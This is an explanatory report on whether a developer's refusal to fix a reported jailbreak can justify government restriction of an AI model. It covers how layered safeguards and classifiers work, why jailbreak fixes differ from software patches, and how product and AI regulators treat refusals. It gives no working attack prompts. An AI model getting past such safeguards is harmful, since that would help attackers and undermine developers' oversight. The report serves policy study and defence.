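# Whether a developer's refusal to fix a reported jailbreak can justify government restriction of its AI model

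## What a jailbreak is and what fixing one involves

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its developer's safeguards. When someone reports one, the developer can change the safeguards to block it, withdraw the model, or do neither. If it does neither, may a government restrict the model? The question became pressing on 12 June 2026, when the US government, after learning of a jailbreak, barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic. The ban lasted 18 days.

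Whether a refusal to fix a jailbreak can justify restricting a model depends on how the model's safeguards work. Fixing a jailbreak is less clearly defined than fixing a software bug, and "refusing to fix" one can mean several things.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes misuse safeguards in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. The term covers everything a developer adds for that purpose: training the model to refuse, filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access. Some officials and companies call a jailbreak a "bypass".

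A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few blocked behaviours. For example, a model that should refuse all help with breaking into computers might answer one type of question about one type of program but still refuse the rest. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies compares it to a recipe that keeps producing accurate and harmful answers, as opposed to a model saying something toxic once.

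Researchers define a universal jailbreak differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, counts a method as universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the test questions in one domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) has a stricter definition, which requires an automatic procedure that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give. A method that works on six questions out of eight, and gets less detailed answers than an unrestricted model would give, could meet the first definition but would not meet the second. So when a company says that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in its model, readers can't learn much from this unless the company also says which definition it is using.

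### How a layered defence works

Every safeguard fails some of the time, so developers use several together. Security engineers call this defence in depth.

Access limits apply before the user types anything. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026, but gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues checks its users' identities so that banned users cannot simply open another account.

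Once the request arrives, it goes through a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Running a good classifier on everything takes a lot of computation, so Cunningham and colleagues first screened all traffic with a classifier that needs less. In one version of their system, this first classifier passed about a tenth of the traffic on to a slower, more accurate one.

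A request that gets through reaches the model, which the developer has trained to decline dangerous requests (refusal training). If the model answers anyway, a classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built checks the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. When a classifier fires on Fable 5, the conversation continues, but a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

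The last layer works after the fact. Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days and searches it for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. A developer can then suspend or ban accounts and, in serious cases, report people to the police.

Someone who gets past one layer of safeguards may still be stopped by the next, or may get through and lose the account a day later. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that they could be caught before anyone used them at scale. The field as a whole has not gone much beyond this modest aim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that layered safeguards are increasingly common but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026),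 from the testing organisation FAR.AI, found that several leading models did not meet even a minimal standard.

Nearly all of this depends on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can run a copy, and the AI Security Institute judges most of these layers largely infeasible. Refusing to fix a jailbreak is therefore mainly an issue for models that stay on computers the developer controls.

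### The safety margin

A developer can adjust how readily a classifier blocks requests. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set theirs so that it would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A stricter setting catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier blocks. Developers deliberately accept some false positives by having the classifier block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin.

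To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and its developer can choose between two settings.

| Invented figures | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Harmful requests missed | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 9,990 | 30 | 500 |
| Harmful share of everything blocked | 19% | 2% |

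The stricter setting stops two more harmful requests but also refuses 470 more harmless ones, or 235 for each extra attack it catches. Harmless requests are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more mistaken refusals than attacks caught. Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on what the two attackers would have obtained. It probably isn't if they would have got a slightly better scam email, but inconveniencing 470 programmers seems justified if it keeps someone from getting a working attack on a hospital network.

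The share of real use that safeguards block or flag varies a lot. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic and that theirs flagged 0.05%. Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic deliberately made broad, triggered in just under 5% of sessions at launch. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one session can hold many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. Averages also hide differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper on the same method, found that the filter wrongly blocked 1.50% of chemistry questions from a general exam but 26.05% of those from a much harder set, so a working chemist would be blocked far more often than a student.

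A better classifier can ease the trade-off. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions, though some of that gain came from the fact that the earlier classifier blocked almost all of biology. For the next model, Fable 5.1, the company kept a wide margin in cybersecurity and still had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But improving a classifier takes time, and a developer that has just received a jailbreak report must work with the one it has.

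What counts as a false positive is debatable. The system card defines it as blocking a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses, but Anthropic deliberately blocks this work on Fable 5 because it cannot yet distinguish testers from attackers. Blocking a tester's harmless request is therefore not a false positive under the system card's definition. A developer that counts this way will report less disruption from its safeguards than its customers experience.

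The margin also affects how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes "minor" jailbreaks, which mostly get the model to do something inside the margin, such as routine security work that the classifier blocks only as a precaution. A wider margin leaves more of these to find. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 as minor. The reasoning is sound up to a point, but Anthropic is a party to the dispute and also decides where the margin ends and real danger begins.

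### Why a fix is not like a software patch

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that common software flaws tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as a program that fails to check what a user types into it. An engineer can fix such a flaw by correcting the faulty lines, often with a small edit. But many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For example, researchers have tried for over a decade to protect image-recognition systems from images that fool them, and have made little progress.

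Developers usually fix a jailbreak by training the model, its classifier or both on more examples, because both learned their behaviour from examples and there is seldom a faulty line of code to correct. Clymer and colleagues describe a scheme in which the developer would add each newly found jailbreak to the training data for the model and its classifiers, and update them every 24 hours. In practice, updates can take longer. Anthropic's biology update took several weeks, during which staff rewrote the rules, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested the result.

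Training on examples may teach the system to recognise the reported prompt but miss close variants, or to reject anything that looks similar. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) measured both problems on small open models. Harmful requests that a model had answered were collected, a repair was applied, and the model was then tested on rewordings of each request and on harmless requests with similar vocabulary or structure. On Google's Gemma 4B, one repair raised refusals of the harmful requests from 18% to 87%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 99% to 28%. With another method, the model did about as well on the harmful requests and still answered 87% of the harmless ones. The effect on harmless requests depends heavily on the method, though neither repair caught every variant. These repairs adjusted the model's internal signals as it ran, whereas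 Anthropic's fix in June 2026 was a new classifier. The percentages therefore don't transfer, though the pattern may. Anthropic said that its classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during ordinary coding. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variants.

The word "fixed" is ambiguous when applied to jailbreaks. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable AI weakness as a class, and each particular attack as a separate vulnerability within it. A developer can honestly say that it has fixed a reported attack even when a critic is right that the weakness is still there.

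Some security flaws outside AI can't be fully fixed either. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general cure, and the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers handle both much as AI developers handle jailbreaks: they block known attacks where they can, make new ones harder and add other defences around the weak spot. Unlike most software makers, though, the developer of a hosted AI model doesn't have to wait for customers to install a fix. It can protect every user at once with a new classifier or, if there is no good classifier yet, switch the model off for everybody the same day. If regulators ask for withdrawal, it is therefore at least technically easy.

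### Four kinds of refusal

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side of the June dispute in a post on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Fixing a jailbreak is different from withdrawing a model, and people use "refusing to fix" for four kinds of conduct.

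A developer may ignore the report, either by choice or because nobody has the job of reading such reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Of the policies that did deal with AI flaws, only 27% accepted jailbreaks. A developer that ignores a report has made no judgement about the flaw, so a regulator has no reasoning to weigh.

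A developer may also study the report and deny that it shows a fault. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the report showed. Such a denial may be correct or self-serving, and outsiders can check it by giving other models the same task and measuring the capability gain. This gain is what the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. If there is no gain, the jailbreak may not be worth fixing.

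A third developer agrees to fix the flaw but keeps the model running in the meantime. Both sides accept that there is a fault, but they disagree about whether the model should stay available during the days or weeks before the repair is ready. Clymer and colleagues distinguish fixing a safeguard from restricting access. Their developer routinely hardens the faulty safeguard but restricts access only in an extreme case, and their example allows a month for bringing the risk back down. Whether it is reasonable to wait depends on how long the repair will take and what attackers could do before then. In its June statement, Anthropic also objected to withdrawal, arguing that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Denial and refusal to withdraw often occur together, but a developer can do either alone.

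The last kind is accepting the risk. The developer admits that the flaw is real and fixable, but decides that the fix would block too much legitimate work. In the invented example, the company stays on the looser setting, knowing that three harmful requests in every 10,000 will get through. All developers accept some risk when they release a model, since none can block everything. But false positives annoy the developer's own customers, who can leave, while the victims of a missed attack may never have used the product. So a company left to itself will probably set the margin narrower than those victims would choose.

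A developer with no fix available is close to this last position. It can't refuse to make a repair that doesn't exist, but it can still choose whether to withdraw the model. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks lets assessors raise the severity of one that will take a long time to patch, so by the company's own standard, being unable to fix a flaw is a reason for more concern.

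## How regulators treat makers of software and products that leave a reported flaw open

Long before AI models existed, some makers of software, cars and household goods refused to act on reports that their products were dangerous. Regulators responded under various laws, few of which make refusal an offence in itself. A refusal usually ends the attempt to settle the matter by agreement. To go further, the regulator has to show that the product is dangerous or that the maker broke the law.

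### Software flaws

In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the early internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, and researchers began reporting the flaws they found to it. CERT/CC passed each report to the software's maker and kept the details private while the maker worked on a fix. Security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and publish it after an agreed time.

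CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not the maker had released a patch. It allowed exceptions, for example when attackers were already using the flaw or when a repair meant changing an established technical standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day period, although CERT/CC negotiates the date with makers.

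CERT/CC cannot order a repair. It can only publish the flaw, and a maker that refuses outright gets the same 45 days from the report as one that stalls. Refusal matters more under the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a private security company. VulnCheck normally waits 120 days, or 7 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, but it may publish sooner if the maker says it does not intend to fix the problem. This is reasonable, since the delay is meant to give the maker time for a repair.

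On 23 February 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with ASUS, a Taiwanese company whose home routers had several security flaws. According to the FTC, the default username and password were both "admin", and a hacker could bypass the login screen of the routers' storage service just by visiting a particular web address. American Banker's *Security Flaws Put Home Networks at Risk* reports that hackers got into more than 12,900 customers' storage devices in February 2014.

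The FTC's complaint alleged that ASUS waited several months to release patches and did not properly tell customers about them, according to JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Manufacturer of Home Network Routers*. The routers' update tool often showed the software as current when a newer, safer version existed. The FTC also faulted ASUS for lacking an adequate process to receive and address outside reports of security flaws, one of several failures listed in WilmerHale's *FTC Settles with Computer Hardware Provider*.

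The legal charge was broader than slowness. As Hutnik (2016) explains in *FTC Announces Settlement with ASUS over Insecure Routers and Cloud Services*, the FTC alleged that ASUS had failed to take reasonable steps to secure its products, which it called an unfair practice, and had misled customers about their security. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

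- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

A slow response is relevant to the first two conditions because it gives attackers more time, and customers who have not heard of a flaw can do little to protect themselves. But because ASUS settled, no court decided whether slowness alone would have been unlawful. The final order did not take the routers off the market, but according to the FTC it required ASUS to run a security programme with independent audits for 20 years and to notify customers about updates.

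The FTC could apply this test to jailbreaks fairly easily. Likely injury is enough, so the agency would not have to wait for a victim. Under the third condition, it would weigh the same trade-off that developers face when they set a safety margin. A developer could defend leaving a minor jailbreak open if it had measured both sides of that trade-off, but would struggle to if it had never read the report. It is less clear how the test would treat victims who never used the model, since it concerns injury to consumers.

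The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes handling flaws a legal duty for makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Before the Act, companies' approach to disclosure came mainly from voluntary efforts, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready*. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A flaw that nobody has exploited does not trigger the reporting duty, even if the maker has refused to fix it.

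ComplexDiscovery reports that most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to repair flaws "without delay", taking account of the risk, and maintain a policy on coordinated disclosure. Under Article 54, a national authority that has good reason to suspect a significant cybersecurity risk must evaluate the product, including how its manufacturer handles flaws. If the authority finds a breach of the Act, it must give the manufacturer a reasonable period to correct, withdraw or recall the product. If the manufacturer does not do enough in that time, the authority must restrict the product or remove it from the national market.

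Of these regimes, this one gives refusal the most weight, because the authority imposes its own restriction when a maker fails to act. But the authority must already have found a breach. Article 57 also allows authorities to act on the basis of danger alone. They can require measures against products that comply with the Act but still present a significant cybersecurity risk and endanger, for instance, people's health or essential services.

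### The Peloton treadmill

Peloton, an American maker of exercise equipment, learned on 3 March 2021 that a six-year-old had died after being trapped under its Tread+ treadmill. The next day it reported the death to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for household goods. The CPSC asked for a recall, but Peloton resisted.

The CPSC can order a recall only after offering the company a hearing, which can take a long time, but it can warn the public much sooner. On 17 April it published an urgent warning that cited 39 incidents, including the death, and told people with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill. To do this, it had to find that public health and safety required a quick notice, and it had to include a summary of Peloton's reply. Peloton (2021) called the warning inaccurate and misleading, and said that owners who followed the instructions had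 no reason to stop using the treadmill.

Peloton's shares fell 10% on the next trading day, according to *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up* (Wahba, 2021). Its chief executive, John Foley, dismissed the idea of stopping sales. Less than three weeks after the warning, Peloton agreed to a voluntary recall, stopped selling the Tread+ and offered full refunds. In the company's joint announcement with the CPSC (2021), Foley apologised for Peloton's first response to the recall request.

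A $19,065,000 fine followed in January 2023. The settlement, CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), attributes $16,025,000 to reporting the hazard late and $3,040,000 to distributing 38 treadmills after the recall, and none to refusing the recall. According to the CPSC's staff, Peloton had received reports of the hazard since December 2018, and had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects pulled under the machine by the time it told the regulator. Peloton admitted no violation.

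Public warnings have since become a common response to refusal. The CPSC issued 63 warnings in 2024 after companies refused a recall, up from 38 in 2023, according to Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025). For 2025, Product Safety Letter's *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (2026) counts 422 recalls and estimates that there would have been 541, or 119 more, if every company named in a warning had agreed to a recall.

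### ARC's airbag inflators

ARC Automotive, a Tennessee company, makes inflators, the metal canisters that fill airbags with gas. A few have burst and thrown metal fragments into the car. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating in July 2015, and on 27 April 2023 it demanded that ARC recall inflators from a population of 67 million. NHTSA had tentatively concluded that welding debris could block the gas outlet and make the canister burst, and it listed seven ruptures in the United States, one of them fatal.

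Despite the word "demand", the agency wrote that its letter was neither a formal decision nor an order. ARC could decline if it explained why by 11 May, but the agency might then begin formal proceedings.

ARC Automotive (2023) refused on the day of the deadline. It argued that the ruptures came from isolated manufacturing errors, and that carmakers had already dealt with these by recalling the affected batches. It pointed to a test programme agreed with NHTSA, in which none of 918 inflators from older cars burst. It also argued that NHTSA could not make it conduct a recall, because the law places that duty on carmakers when a part came with the new car.

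The test result is weak evidence against a rare fault, because the programme tested only 459 inflators of each of two designs. If 1% of a design's inflators were faulty, the chance of seeing no ruptures in 459 tests would be 0.99^459, or about 1%. The tests could therefore rule out a failure rate above roughly 1%, but they would probably have missed a much rarer fault. Seven ruptures among 67 million inflators is about one in ten million, although the rate per deployment must be higher because most airbags never deploy.

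NHTSA and ARC mainly disagreed about whether such a rare fault is a defect. NHTSA relied on court rulings that define a defect as a significant number of failures in normal operation, where "significant" means only more than a trivial number. ARC replied that any mass-produced item fails occasionally, and that seven unrelated failures did not show a fault in the whole population. Developers and officials can similarly disagree about whether a narrow jailbreak is an isolated lapse or a sign that the safeguards are generally weak.

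After a refusal, NHTSA must follow the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. It publishes an initial decision and the information behind it, then gives the maker and anyone else interested a chance to argue against it, usually at a public meeting. Only then can it make a final decision, and if it finds a safety defect, it must order the maker to notify owners and remedy the fault. The Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce the order under another section of the U.S. Code. The government lost such a case in 1988 against General Motors over the brakes on its X-car models.

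NHTSA issued its initial decision on the ARC inflators in September 2023 and confirmed it with fuller reasoning in the summer of 2024. The confirmed decision also covered the vehicles containing the inflators, so that a recall order could reach the carmakers. Several carmakers objected that years of investigation had not established a systemic defect. In December 2024 the agency paused the process, saying it needed to investigate further (Krisher 2024, *U.S. hits pause on massive recall*). The case was still pending in spring 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's article *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, so NHTSA had not ordered a recall three years after ARC refused one.

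### What a refusal changes

ARC's refusal moved the dispute from a request to a formal procedure, but NHTSA still had to prove a defect. Most disputes end before that stage, and NHTSA rarely has to order a recall. Sidley reports that of the 997 vehicle and equipment recalls in the United States in 2025, manufacturers began 88% without any involvement from NHTSA and 12% after an investigation. NHTSA ordered none of them. Its power to order a recall probably encourages companies to agree.

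Nobody had refused a recall before NHTSA issued the order that Sidley's article describes. Replacement inflators marked DTN60DB, apparently made in China and imported illegally, had ruptured in twelve crashes, killing ten people and severely injuring two. NHTSA's *Final Decision*, issued on 29 April 2026, banned their sale and import and ordered any manufacturer or importer to recall them. It records no earlier recall request. The Chinese company whose name appeared on the parts suggested that they were counterfeit, but NHTSA replied that this did not matter because the inflators were dangerous whoever had made them.

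NHTSA also moved much faster than it had with ARC. It published its initial decision on 2 April, allowed 15 days for comments and issued the order 27 days after that decision, just over six months after opening the formal investigation. The evidence was far stronger, since every one of these inflators known to have been in a crash had ruptured, and the agency could expect little legal resistance. A regulator that can prove serious danger does not need to wait for a refusal, and it can act quickly while still hearing objections.

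Peloton's case also departs from the pattern, because its refusal led to a public warning and then an agreement, without a formal order. In the ASUS case, the slow response was itself part of the alleged misconduct. The Cyber Resilience Act will go further, since leaving a serious flaw open can breach the Act's duty to repair. A refusal therefore matters legally in itself where a law already requires makers to deal with reported flaws. Without such a duty, the regulator needs evidence of danger or another breach, and the refusal is mainly a sign that a voluntary solution is unlikely.

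### Where the comparison with AI models is weak

Inflators and treadmills hurt people during ordinary use, so regulators could count injuries and deaths. A jailbreak does harm only when someone uses it for a harmful purpose, and a report may arrive before anyone has. The regulator then has to estimate how much the jailbreak would add to what an attacker can do. Routers are a closer comparison because their flaws also do harm only when an attacker exploits them, but the FTC could cite thousands of known break-ins when it acted against ASUS.

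The remedies also differ. A carmaker can replace an inflator, and a recall order assumes that such a repair is possible. An order to "fix" a jailbreak would have to specify how well the model must resist variants of the reported prompt. The older cases also offer little guidance on a developer that admits a flaw but leaves it open because the repair would block too much legitimate work. Peloton and ARC denied that their products were defective, and the FTC accused ASUS of delay and neglect.

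A public warning would probably be less useful for a jailbreak than it was for Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. Parents could protect their children by unplugging the treadmill, and the bad publicity gave Peloton a reason to settle. The people most at risk from a jailbroken model may not be its users, in which case they couldn't protect themselves by not using it, and a warning detailed enough to verify could help attackers. A regulator dealing with a serious jailbreak therefore has fewer useful options between a private request and a binding restriction.

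The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover a model that people use only through a website. The Act regulates products, and it covers remote computing mainly when a product needs it to function. The EU regulates AI models under a separate law, the AI Act.

A developer can quickly switch a model that runs on its own computers off and on again, so a short emergency restriction is more effective than a product recall and easier to reverse. The ban on DTN60DB inflators did not remove those already in cars, and one killed an eleventh person on 27 August 2026, according to Rambler's *Air bag inflator kills 11th person* (2026). But an emergency restriction on a model also cuts off every legitimate user at once, including those who have no good substitute.

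## AI law before June 2026 and the blocking of Grok

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, the European Union, China and California already had laws that covered advanced AI models. A refusal to fix a jailbreak can breach the broader duties in these laws, although none of them directly prohibits leaving one open. The laws differ most in what an official must show before restricting a model. Earlier that year, Indonesia and Malaysia, which had no dedicated AI law, blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users made sexual images of real people with it and the companies' response was inadequate.

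### What the EU AI Act requires after a jailbreak report

The AI Act has special rules for the most capable models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

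Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. It does not mention jailbreaks, so whether a developer must fix one depends on how much it adds to a systemic risk.

Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55. Most developers of the most advanced models, including Anthropic, have signed it. The Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. Safeguards can meet this standard without being impossible to bypass, so a narrow jailbreak is not necessarily a breach.

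Before releasing a model, a developer must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and describing foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. If a researcher later reports a jailbreak that gets the model to help with cyberattacks, the developer must judge whether the jailbreak seriously undermines the explanation. If it does, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report within a reasonable time. If the developer then finds the risk unacceptable, it must improve the safeguards and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

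A developer that signs the Code therefore accepts that it may have to withdraw a model without any order from the Commission. But it makes these judgements itself, using criteria it wrote. If it concludes that a jailbreak is minor, it can leave it unfixed as long as it can defend that conclusion. The Code allows developers to use the capabilities of other models on the market as evidence, so Anthropic could have used its argument about GPT-5.5 here. A developer that never read the jailbreak report would be in a weaker position, because the Code requires it to keep monitoring the model after release.

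The Code sets no deadline for fixing a jailbreak. It does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm, for example to someone's health or property

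A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm doesn't trigger any of these deadlines. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty similarly doesn't cover flaws that nobody has exploited.

The Code also says that a developer can't normally delay publication of independent evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days if the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That is about six weeks, close to the 45 days CERT/CC gives software makers. The developer may ask for longer if publication would materially increase the risk, as it often will when a serious jailbreak has no fix.

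### How the European Commission can restrict a model

If the Commission disagrees with a developer's judgement, it can use Article 93 of the Act to "request" that the developer take measures to reduce a risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). Before requesting risk-reducing measures, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. The article does not repeat this condition for withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for withdrawing a model as for improving its filters, since EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

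Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with its requests. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to fix a jailbreak is therefore punishable in itself once the Commission has requested the fix. Before that, the Commission would have to show that leaving the jailbreak open breached the Act, most likely the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

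The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the European Commission requests anything. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The Commission's guidance on the new powers describes informal talks as the AI Office's first choice, to be followed by formal powers if talks are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls restriction, withdrawal and recall the most extreme measures available. A dispute like the one over Fable 5 would therefore probably begin with talks about a fix. A developer that promised a new classifier by a certain date might be able to keep its model available in the meantime.

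The developer also has a right to be heard. Article 94 of the Act applies a rule from the EU's general product law, which gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. Before fining a developer, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The developer can see the documents behind the findings, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce any fine.

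The same regulation, adopted on 20 July 2026, allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and the Commission must also find, on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. By contrast, the Cyber Resilience Act allows authorities to act against dangerous products even when they comply with the law. A developer might challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures, because the Commission created it in procedural rules, and the articles of the AI Act on which those rules rest do not mention such measures.

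The Commission could not yet use any of these powers when the United States acted against Fable 5. Developers' duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares reported at the time. Enforcement began on that date as planned. Amendments in July had postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk AI systems, but left Articles 55, 93 and 101 unchanged. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, but Fable 5 is too new to qualify.

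### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules, but they do not apply until 1 January 2027.

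Neither law requires a developer to report a jailbreak merely because someone has found it. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, the incidents that count under the New York law include a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. California's list is much the same. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that left a dangerous jailbreak open would therefore usually have nothing to report until someone used it to cause a disaster.

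A developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk, according to JD Supra. New York allows 72 hours, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A refusal could still break California's law in another way. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that refused to patch a serious jailbreak would be in breach if, for example, it had promised in its framework to patch such jailbreaks within a month, but not if it had promised nothing specific. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

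In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that was stronger than the state's final law. It would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the version that National Law Review describes, developers would also have had to report a "critical failure" of their technical controls, which might have included a serious jailbreak. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they brought the law close to California's.

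In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and allowed the attorney general to sue over an imminent threat to public safety.

Neither surviving law, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, lets an agency order a model's withdrawal. New York's new AI office can make rules to carry out the RAISE Act, but it would struggle to derive a recall power from a disclosure law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build up evidence for future regulation. The law does this poorly for reported jailbreaks because the state usually learns of them too late.

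President Trump issued an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, ten days before the government restricted Fable 5. The order set up a clearinghouse for information about vulnerabilities and voluntary testing of models before release, under a framework that officials completed in August. It gave no official the power to block a release. An executive order can tell agencies how to use powers they already have, but the president generally needs a law from Congress to impose new duties on private companies. The administration therefore needed an existing law to restrict Fable 5, and it chose the one on export controls.

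### China's duty to correct the model

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. Under Article 14, a company that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem through measures such as training the model further, and report it to the authorities. If a user uses the service illegally, the company must also act against that user, for example by issuing a warning or suspending the account.

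Unlawful output triggers this duty however the user obtained it, so the duty covers jailbreaks that produce such output, and nobody has to show that the content has caused harm. Of the laws discussed here, this one comes closest to imposing a general duty to fix jailbreaks. But it covers far more than dangerous capabilities, because unlawful content in China includes material that the government considers a threat to state power or national unity.

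An earlier draft, published in April 2023, gave companies three months to retrain the model so that it would not produce the reported content again. The final version sets no fixed deadline and does not require the company to prevent every recurrence. This change was sensible because variants of a jailbreak often survive a repair.

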